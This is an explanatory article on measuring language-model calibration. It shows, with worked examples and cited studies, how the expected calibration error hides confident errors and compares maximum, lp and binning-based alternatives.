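# Measuring confident errors: worst-case and tail calibration metrics for language models

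## Confidence, accuracy and the expected calibration error

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are correct. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Over many answers, a well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and about 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.6.

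Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, does not measure how confident a model is in its wrong answers. Two models can both be right nine times in ten, while one gives its wrong answers at low confidence and the other gives them at the same high confidence as its right ones. Low confidence signals that a reader should check the answer, or lets a program pass the question to a person. A confident error, which is a wrong answer at or above some chosen confidence level, such as 0.99, gives no such signal. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), an average over all answers that can be small even when a model is often wrong on the answers it is most confident in.

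Developers seldom publish even the average calibration error. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI had included a calibration result in its earlier report on GPT-4. Most benchmarks in use already supply the confidence value and the mark of right or wrong that a calibration metric needs for each question, so lack of data does not explain the omission.

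### Where the confidence value comes from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and anyone who can see those probabilities can turn them into a confidence value. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

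The first factor is the probability of the first token, $y_1$, given the question, and each later factor is the probability of the next token given the question and all previous tokens. Each additional token makes the product smaller, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have a product of 0.684 and a geometric mean of 0.88. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that one token is enough.

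An answer's token probability is the probability that the model writes those words, which may not equal the probability that they are true. It also depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a probability.

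A variant called P(True) comes closer to the quantity wanted. The experimenter shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "true". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares this method with asking the model for a percentage and with having it choose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Neither of these two methods needs access to probabilities.

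Researchers now commonly measure a commercial model's confidence by asking it for a number, since developers often do not let outsiders see the token probabilities. Kim and Kang asked for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and told them that 25 meant a pure guess. The models' answers cluster around certain values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of five.

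It also matters when a model states its confidence, at least for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Confidence stated before the reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that its answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train models to give both. The metrics for confident errors concern answers already given, so the later estimate is the natural one to use.

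Some replies contain no usable number. Kim and Kang dropped these replies, which made up about a tenth of the total in their worst case. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead scored a refusal as a randomly chosen answer at 25% confidence, reasoning that a model refusing mostly on hard questions would otherwise look better calibrated than it is. Both approaches are defensible, but such choices change the result. So does the choice between token probabilities and stated numbers. When Kim and Kang read the token probabilities at a different place, the better-calibrated of the two signals changed in 8 of their 20 model-dataset pairs. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the confidence was obtained.

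### Marking the answers

The other input is a mark, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but short written answers need a marking rule, and the choice of rule affects the measured calibration. Kim and Kang's default rule accepted an answer if it matched a reference answer or if one of the two strings contained the other. When they required an exact match instead, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average across 15 pairings of model and dataset. The models' stated confidence was already above accuracy in all 15 and did not change, so the models looked more overconfident even though their answers were the same.

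Many testers now use another language model to grade answers, but it can be too lenient. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, uses a short program that accepts a number only if it lies within a narrow range. A language model given the same answer keys accepted 32 wrong answers, most of them off by one digit.

Rejecting correct answers may do more harm here than accepting wrong ones, because each rejection turns a right answer into an apparent mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a re-marking of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. The original graders had rejected 250 of the answers. The reviewers attributed 143 of these rejections to benchmark errors and 95 to grader errors, leaving 12 real mistakes by the model. These proportions are not a general rate of bad marking, because the model had up to five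 attempts at each question on two of the benchmarks. Questions with a faulty answer key were therefore especially likely to be among those still unsolved.

Grading mistakes matter most at high confidence, where a good model makes few errors. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.99 confidence and only one is wrong, marking two correct answers as wrong triples its measured error count.

### Bins and the reliability diagram

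Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: among answers at confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. No finite test can check this value by value. Confidence can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a value such as 0.8317 may turn up once in a whole test, when the answer is simply right or wrong.

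The remedy is to pool answers with similar confidence. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into $M$ ranges of equal width, called bins, each including its upper edge. With ten bins, an answer at 0.90 belongs to the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and an answer at 0.91 belongs to the next one up. For each bin, the tester computes the gap, which is the average confidence of all the answers in the bin minus their accuracy, the share that are right. A positive gap means that the model is overconfident in that bin, and a negative gap means that it is underconfident.

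A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mark overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Each point is better placed at the bin's average confidence than at its midpoint, as *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, does. The choice matters near the top of the range, where 100 answers at 0.99 confidence with 99 of them right are perfectly calibrated but would appear underconfident by 0.04 if plotted at the bin's midpoint of 0.95. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so they print a histogram of the confidence values above it.

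In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions using only five confidence values. At each value, A gives as many answers as B.

| Confidence | Answers | A: right | A: accuracy | A: gap | B: right | B: accuracy | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 180 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0 | 140 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0 | 160 | 0.80 | 0 |
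| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0 | 180 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 69 | 0.69 | +0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 729 | 0.729 | +0.030 | 729 | 0.729 | +0.030 |

With ten bins defined as in Guo and colleagues, each of the five confidence values falls in its own bin and the other five bins are empty. Model A's diagram follows the diagonal except at a confidence of 0.60, where its accuracy is 0.50. Model B's follows the diagonal up to 0.90, then drops to an accuracy of 0.69 at a confidence of 0.99.

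Even the choice of which edge a bin includes matters for a model that favours round numbers. If each bin included its lower edge instead, the answers at 0.90 and 0.99 would share a bin. Model B would have 249 of those 300 answers right, an accuracy of 0.83 against an average confidence of 0.93, and the gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.10.

### The expected calibration error

The ECE condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the sizes of the gaps, each weighted by the share of answers in its bin:

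$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, and $n$ is the total number of answers. $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the bin's accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is its average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin, and an ECE of 0.05 means that the two differ by five percentage points on average.

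The paper usually cited for the expected calibration error is *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), though the same authors had already defined it in a preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). Both papers use ten bins and pair the measure with the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin. They deal with yes/no classifiers, which output the probability that a case belongs to a given class, and compare that probability with the share of cases that did belong to it. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) notes that this left open how to draw the bins and what to do when there are more than two possible answers. Guo and colleagues had settled both questions by using bins of equal width and counting only the probability of the class that the model picks. Their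 version suits language models well because a tester can treat whatever answer the model gives as the pick. They also drew attention to the subject by finding that, on a standard image-recognition test, a modern network of 110 layers was more accurate than an older one of five layers, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence matched its accuracy.

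The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token probabilities read after the bare question were on average below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, while those read after the original prompt were above it in all 20. The mean ECE was nearly the same in both cases (0.309 and 0.308). To show the direction of the error, ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy.

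Calibration also differs from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues note that a model can have an ECE near zero if it gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Such confidence does not help identify the wrong answers. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Some researchers use "calibration" to mean this ranking ability, as in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026).

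For the two invented models the sums are short. Average confidence is the same for both, because A and B give the same number of answers at each of the five values:

$$\frac{300 \times 0.60 + 200 \times 0.70 + 200 \times 0.80 + 200 \times 0.90 + 100 \times 0.99}{1000} = 0.759.$$

Both have 729 answers right, an accuracy of 72.9%. Each model has just one bin with a gap, so a single term of the ECE survives:

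$$\mathrm{ECE}_A = \tfrac{300}{1000} \times |0.50 - 0.60| = 0.030, \qquad \mathrm{ECE}_B = \tfrac{100}{1000} \times |0.69 - 0.99| = 0.030.$$

In this example the ECE equals the plain difference between average confidence and accuracy, 0.759 minus 0.729, because neither model is underconfident in any bin. Negative gaps would offset positive ones in the plain difference but add to them in the ECE.

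The two models have the same accuracy, average confidence and ECE. At a confidence of 0.99, which implies one error per 100 answers, model A makes one error per 100 and model B makes 31. The ECE doesn't reflect this difference because B's gap between confidence and accuracy is three times as large as A's but occurs on a third as many answers.

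## How a small average hides confident wrong answers

Models A and B have the same ECE because ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the answers. ECE can also hide confident errors in three other ways. It measures gaps as differences, even where a ratio would be more informative. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. It also combines types of questions on which the model's reliability differs widely.

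### Weighting by share

A group of answers that makes up a share $w$ of the test and has a gap of size $g$ adds $w \times g$ to the ECE. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives 20 of the answers a confidence of 0.99, and gets ten of those 20 wrong. The gap is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, which adds 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098 to the ECE. If the other 980 answers are perfectly calibrated, the ECE of the whole test is about 0.01, the same as for a model whose confidence is one percentage point too high on every answer. In general, a model with an ECE of 0.01 can give roughly 1% of all its answers a confidence of 0.99 and get them wrong, whether those wrong answers are half of a group of 20 or all of a group of ten.

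*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical ECE of 0.05, which could come from moderate errors across the whole confidence scale or from a small cluster of very confident wrong answers in an otherwise well-calibrated model. The paper calls the second pattern more dangerous in practice. Fifty answers in 1,000, all wrong at 0.99 confidence, are enough to produce an ECE of about 0.05. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove more generally that the ECE can stay tiny while the risk from overconfidence, measured on their own scale, grows without limit.

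Current models with nearly equal ECEs can also differ in calibration error at high confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors for a task in which models fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had ECEs of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13, but their calibration errors at the highest level of confidence were 0.008, 0.12 and 0.05. Someone who planned to accept only the most confident answers would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.2, but could not tell this from the ECEs.

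The weights keep small bins from dominating the average, since a bin with three answers can show a huge gap by chance. But they also reduce the effect of a real gap in a small group of answers.

### Differences instead of ratios

In the ECE, a shortfall of 0.02 counts the same everywhere on the confidence scale. Its effect on the number of errors varies a great deal. At confidence $c$ the model implies an error rate of $1-c$. With a gap of $g$ the true error rate is $1-c+g$, so errors are

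$$\frac{1-c+g}{1-c} = 1 + \frac{g}{1-c}$$

times as common as stated. The closer $c$ is to 1, the smaller the denominator and the more a given gap matters.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Errors implied per 1,000 | Errors made per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 400 | 420 | 1.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.02 | 1 | 21 | 21 |

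By this measure, the two invented models differ greatly. Model A's errors at a confidence of 0.60 are 1.25 times as common as its confidence implies, while model B's at 0.99 are 31 times as common. Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that a gap should always be read relative to $1-c$. In their example, a gap of 0.05 raises the error rate from 45% to 50% at a confidence of 0.55, but doubles it from 5% to 10% at 0.95.

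Their argument is persuasive for some uses of confidence and weaker for others. Every row of the table has 20 extra errors per 1,000 answers. If all errors are equally serious and people treat all answers alike, they do the same harm at any confidence level, and the difference is the right thing to measure. The ratio matters when the confidence value decides what happens to an answer. Suppose a program's owner can tolerate one error in 100, so the program lets answers at 0.99 through unchecked. It will let through three errors in every 100 of those answers.

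### Cancellation inside a bin

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.91, all of them right, and 50 answers at 0.99, of which 45 are right. All 100 fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But the answers at 0.91 are underconfident by 0.09, and those at 0.99 are overconfident by 0.09. The model made five errors at 0.99, ten times as many as its confidence implied.

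This happens because the formula averages over the whole bin before taking the absolute value of the gap. Splitting the bin at 0.95 would give an average gap of 0.09 for these 100 answers. On any fixed set of answers, splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning underestimates the true calibration error and supports this with experiments on two image-recognition datasets. Nixon and colleagues point out that when a new method lowers the ECE, it is hard to tell whether calibration has improved or whether more errors now cancel.

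Even without exact cancellation, a well-calibrated majority can hide a badly calibrated minority in the same bin. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes an image classifier with a calibration gap of only 0.0215 in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Most answers in that bin had confidence above 0.98 and were well calibrated. The gap was large between 0.90 and 0.96, where the density of answers was higher than in any of the nine lower bins, yet neither the ECE nor the reliability diagram showed the problem. Narrower bins would have shown it, but they hold fewer answers, so their measured accuracy fluctuates more.

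### Cancellation and dilution across kinds of question

Bins group answers by confidence alone, so one bin can mix questions the model handles well with questions it handles badly, and their calibration errors can cancel. Narrower bins don't prevent this when the answers have the same confidence.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example. They used a separate predictor to estimate how likely each of Qwen3-8B's answers was to be correct, and had already calibrated it within each topic. Among computer security answers that it rated 70% to 80% likely to be correct, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor looked well calibrated. They then split these answers by the model's written reasoning. Where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, accuracy was 50.0%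 at an average confidence of 75.6%. The remaining answers were 90.6% accurate at an average confidence of 76.4%. These figures imply that the less accurate set made up about two in five of the answers.

Differences in question difficulty can systematically produce this kind of mixture. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study, with analyses fixed in advance, of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models answered six sets of questions and stated their confidence in each answer. On average, they claimed 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The usual explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy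 does.

The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping the rest of the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the real probability, so each stated probability can be checked exactly. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Some models had evidently memorized the tables, but the shift from overconfidence to underconfidence also appeared in the half of the responses that showed no sign of memorization.

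The ECE hides errors most when a model's confidence hardly changes with difficulty, because easy and hard questions then share bins and their errors can offset each other. A model that lowers its confidence on hard questions puts them in a different bin from the easy ones, where the ECE can register both gaps. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty (a slope of 0.996), as happens when a model gives much the same confidence to every question. Its confidence averaged about 80%. At that level it would be underconfident by about 12 points on the easy 20-year questions and overconfident by about 70 points on the hard one-year questions. Its ECE was 0.267, exactly the difference between its average confidence and its average score. The two can be equal only if no bin shows net underconfidence, so underconfidence on the easy questions had offset part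 of the overconfidence on the hard ones.

The same study contains a starker pairing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 173 reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test. Its average confidence was similar on the two sets:

| Question set | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
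| LSAT logic | 86 | 36 | 41.9% | 80.9% | +39.1 points |
| SAT reading | 173 | 169 | 97.7% | 84.2% | −13.5 points |
| Both together | 259 | 205 | 79.2% | 83.1% | +3.9 points |

The ECE was 0.39 on the logic puzzles and 0.14 on the reading questions. The ECE for the two sets together must lie between 0.04, the overall difference between confidence and accuracy, and 0.22, the weighted average of the two ECEs. Its exact value depends on how much the answers to the two sets share confidence bins. A tester who saw only the combined figure would not know that the model was wrong on most of the logic puzzles while claiming to be about 80% sure. The tester could not identify the danger from the questions alone either, because difficulty depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 got 96.5% of the same puzzles right and was underconfident on them by 15 points.

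When a model is overconfident on every kind of question, its calibration errors don't cancel out in the average, but a small error on a common kind can still dilute a large error on a rare one. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,000 records of patients with rare diseases, sampled from a collection of 10,374. Each record lists the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. From the findings alone, the models had to name up to five diseases in order of likelihood and state a confidence for each. The researchers grouped the cases by how common the disease is and defined ultra-rare diseases as those affecting fewer than one person in 100,000.

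Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the largest of the eight small general models tested, ranked the right disease first in 40.6% of the less rare cases and 4.3% of the ultra-rare ones. Its ECE was 0.42 in the first group and 0.73 in the second. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was around 80% in both groups, although it was about nine times as accurate in the first. This estimate is rough because the researchers used a looser definition of a correct diagnosis when they computed the ECE.

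An ECE of 0.42 on the less rare cases is already poor, but an average would hide how much worse the ultra-rare cases are, at 0.73. If one test case in 20 were ultra-rare, the combined ECE could be no higher than 0.95 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.73 = 0.44, barely above the figure for the less rare group. That group is itself a mix, and one well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for 405 of its 1,167 cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' typical accuracy on less rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%.

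Testers can guard against this by computing calibration separately for each group they care about. Fedorova and colleagues go further by adjusting the confidence values until they are calibrated in every group. Both approaches depend on choosing the right groups. In the computer-security example, the predictor was already calibrated by topic, and the error showed up only in a split that few testers would think to make.

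### When nearly all answers are near 100%

The ECE does expose confident errors when a model gives most of its answers with confidence near the top of the scale, because the top bin's share is then close to 1 and the ECE is close to that bin's gap. Martin-Maroto and colleagues write that low-confidence bins usually hold the most answers, so the ECE mostly reflects the region where miscalibration is least dangerous. Nixon and colleagues report that neural networks instead crowd their predictions at the top, so one or two bins supply most of the ECE. Many language models behave the same way.

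*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports an extreme example. A Qwen model gave 68.9% of its answers to English medical questions a probability above 0.99, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Taken as one bin, they add at least 0.689 × 0.334 = 0.23 to the ECE. On the short factual questions of *MSQA* (2026), which cover many languages and cultures, most models were only 20% to 50% accurate when they claimed more than 90% confidence. The ECE was 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. Michael and colleagues gave models prepared answers, about half of them deliberately false, and asked how likely each was to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 95.7% confidence when 52.1% of the answers were right, and its ECE was 0.45. In each of these cases, the ECE is large enough to show that the model is poorly calibrated.

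All of these models were also wrong often, but a model that is accurate and confident nearly everywhere has a small ECE almost by construction. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the stated and internal confidence of models that answer questions about images. On clean images, where accuracy was 99%, the reliability diagrams for the two were indistinguishable. Yet internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92, while stated confidence did no better than chance, at 0.49.

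Even when all of a model's confidences are close to 1, ECE can hide confident errors because it measures the difference between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.999 and is right 99% of the time has an ECE of 0.009, but it is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies.

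## Maximum calibration error and other worst-case measures

If an average can hide a large gap, the obvious alternative is to report the largest gap. The maximum calibration error (MCE), which Naeini and colleagues paired with the ECE, does exactly that:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{m \in \{1,\ldots,M\}} \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in any bin that holds at least one answer. On a reliability diagram, it is the longest vertical distance between a point and the diagonal. The usual reason for preferring it, given by Guo and colleagues, is that people need to rely on confidence values in high-risk applications, so one may want to minimize the largest gap.

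Models A and B have the same accuracy, average confidence and ECE, but different MCEs. The MCE is 0.10 for model A, from its answers at 0.60 confidence, and 0.30 for model B, from its answers at 0.99 confidence.

The MCE is never smaller than the ECE, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) notes that this makes a limit on the MCE stricter than the same limit on the ECE. An MCE of at most 0.03 ensures an ECE of at most 0.03, but the reverse does not hold, as model B shows.

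Even with unlimited data, the MCE would be an imperfect measure of confident errors. It does not show at what confidence the largest gap occurs, or whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there. Like the ECE, it measures gaps as differences rather than ratios, so a gap of 0.05 at a confidence of 0.60 outweighs a gap of 0.04 at 0.99, where the model is wrong five times as often as its confidence implies.

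### Bins with few answers

With limited data, a handful of answers can determine the MCE. Suppose model A answers four more questions at a confidence of 0.50 and gets all four right. No other answers fall in that bin, so the bin's accuracy is 1 and its gap is −0.50. A's MCE rises from 0.10 to 0.50, above B's 0.30. A's ECE rises only from 0.030 to (300 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50) / 1004 = 0.032.

The new gap comes from underconfidence, whereas most people who ask for a worst case are worried about overconfidence. It is also weak evidence of miscalibration, because a model that is right exactly half the time at 0.50 confidence gets all four answers right one time in 16. It gets all four wrong equally often, which also produces an MCE of 0.50. A's MCE stays at 0.10 only if exactly two of the four are right, which happens six times in 16. Counting only gaps where confidence exceeds accuracy would remove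 the underconfident cases but not the one in which all four answers are wrong.

Guo and colleagues computed the expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE), with 15 bins, for 19 dataset-model pairs before and after recalibration, which adjusts confidence values using a separate set of marked answers. One recalibration method reduced a small network's ECE on 10,000 test images from 3.02% to 1.59% but raised its MCE from 8.02% to 82.35%. A bin with a gap of 82.35% can hold at most 1.9% of the answers, or about 190 images, since a larger bin would push the ECE above 1.59%. A single wrong answer at a confidence of about 0.82, alone in its bin, would have been enough to produce the new MCE. They remark that the MCE seems very sensitive to how the bins are drawn and suits small test sets less well.

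*Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to be calibrated, omits the MCE for this reason, although it describes the worst-case deviation as often more critical than the average in high-stakes uses. The omission is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it leaves high-stakes users without a measure of the worst case.

### The number and kind of bins

The choice of bins can change the MCE even when every bin is well filled. With five bins of width 0.2 instead of ten of width 0.1, model B's answers at 0.90 and 0.99 share a bin, and its MCE drops from 0.30 to 0.10, the same as A's. With a single bin, both models have an MCE of 0.030.

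Splitting a bin can raise the MCE but never lower it. The signed gap of the whole bin is a weighted average of the signed gaps of its parts, so at least one part has an absolute gap at least as large. If no two answers have the same confidence, narrow enough bins hold at most one answer each, and a wrong answer then has a gap equal to its confidence. One error at 0.99 confidence therefore makes the MCE at least 0.99, even though a perfectly calibrated model makes, on average, one such error in every 100 answers at that confidence.

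Many testers therefore use bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 paper on detecting cancer in tissue images, computes the MCE over 15 such bins, because bins of equal width can leave the high-confidence end empty when one class is much rarer than the other. Equal counts prevent a bin from holding only four answers, but they bring back the dilution that the MCE was meant to avoid. In the earlier example, a model gives 20 of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.99 and gets ten of them wrong. With ten equal-count bins, those 20 answers share the top bin with the 80 next most confident. If those 80 are well calibrated, the bin's gap is 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.10, rather than 0.49.

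Binning is also ambiguous when models state round numbers. Model A gave 300 answers at exactly 0.60, enough to fill three bins, and the confidence values don't determine which answer goes in which bin.

### Why the largest measured gap is too large

Cancellation inside bins makes measured calibration errors too small, but random noise tends to increase them. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, explain this effect of noise on the ECE. The gap measured in a bin is the true gap plus noise that averages zero. Because the ECE uses the gap's absolute value, noise tends to make the gap look larger, and even a bin with no true gap will nearly always show one.

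For the MCE the bias is worse, because taking the maximum selects the bin with the most noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, all at confidences close to 0.80, and a tester sorts them into ten bins of 100. Each bin has about a 6% chance of showing a gap of 0.08 or more, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 46%. With 20 bins of 50 answers, that chance rises to about 99%, so a tester learns almost nothing from seeing an MCE of 0.08.

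Gupta and Ramdas argue that comparisons between recalibration methods remain sound, because noise is unlikely to help one method and hurt another. This argument is weaker for comparisons between two language models. If one model seldom uses part of the confidence scale, its bins there are small and noisy, and it is likely to have the larger MCE for that reason alone.

### Between the average and the maximum

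The ECE and the MCE are the two ends of one family of measures. For any $p \geq 1$, one can raise each gap to the power $p$, take the average weighted by share, and then take the $p$-th root:

$$\ell_p\text{-ECE} = \left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ECE. As $p$ grows, large gaps count for more, the result rises or stays the same, and in the limit it equals the MCE. The family gives the following values for the invented models, with ten bins:

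| Measure | Model A | Model A with the four extra answers | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE ($p = 1$) | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| $p = 2$ | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| $p = 4$ | 0.074 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| MCE | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At $p = 2$, model B scores clearly worse than model A, and the four lucky answers do not reverse the order. This makes $p = 2$ seem a better default than either end of the family. A severe error still adds little to the score if its group is small enough, though its contribution shrinks more slowly with group size than it does in the ECE. For example, the model with 20 answers at 0.99 confidence, half of them wrong, scores 0.069, only a little worse than model A.

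Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate the square of this $p = 2$ measure without bins. They sort the answers by confidence, subtract each answer's confidence from its mark, and multiply each difference by the next one. Where the model is calibrated, these products average zero. Where it is overconfident or underconfident, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign, so the average is positive. The result is still an average over all answers, and the guarantee is loose at ordinary test sizes. With 1,000 answers, the estimate is guaranteed to fall within 0.087 of its expected value nine times in ten, while the squared errors of models A and B are only 0.003 and 0.009.

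### A guarantee that holds in every bin at once

A tester may be unable to measure a model's worst gap reliably, but it is possible to replace the model's confidence values with new ones whose worst gap has a known limit. The method is histogram binning, and it works in three steps:

1. Collect $n$ marked answers, sort them by confidence and divide them into $B$ bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, compute the share of answers that are right.
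3. When a new answer's confidence falls in a bin, report that share as its confidence.

Gupta and Ramdas prove a limit on the error of the new values. Their result concerns any yes/no outcome, and whether an answer is right is such an outcome. Choose a tolerated probability of failure, $\alpha$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the true accuracy in every bin lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2\,(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

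of the confidence reported for it. The logarithm is the natural one, and $\lfloor n/B \rfloor$ is $n/B$ rounded down. They call this conditional calibration. Under the weaker notion of marginal calibration, the limit holds for a randomly chosen answer with probability $1 - \alpha$, which leaves room for a small bin that is always wrong.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The share of right answers in a bin is an average of about $n/B$ independent outcomes, each scored 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of $k$ such outcomes differs from its expected value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. By the union bound, the probability that this happens in at least one of $B$ bins is at most $B$ times as large. Setting $2Be^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\alpha$, with $k = \lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1$, and solving for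 $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

The proof is difficult because the same answers determine both the bin edges and the shares inside the bins. Earlier proofs avoided this by using half the data for each. Gupta and Ramdas show that the answers strictly between two edges behave like fresh independent draws, so each bin loses only the answer at its edge.

Take 2,900 answers, ten bins and a 10% chance of failure. Each bin holds 290 answers, $\log(2 \times 10 / 0.1)$ is 5.30, and

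$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{5.30}{2 \times 289}} = 0.096.$$

For the weaker, marginal guarantee with a margin of 0.1, the new analysis requires 1,500 answers, down from about 17,500 in the earlier one. In practice, about 500 were enough on a dataset of credit defaults.

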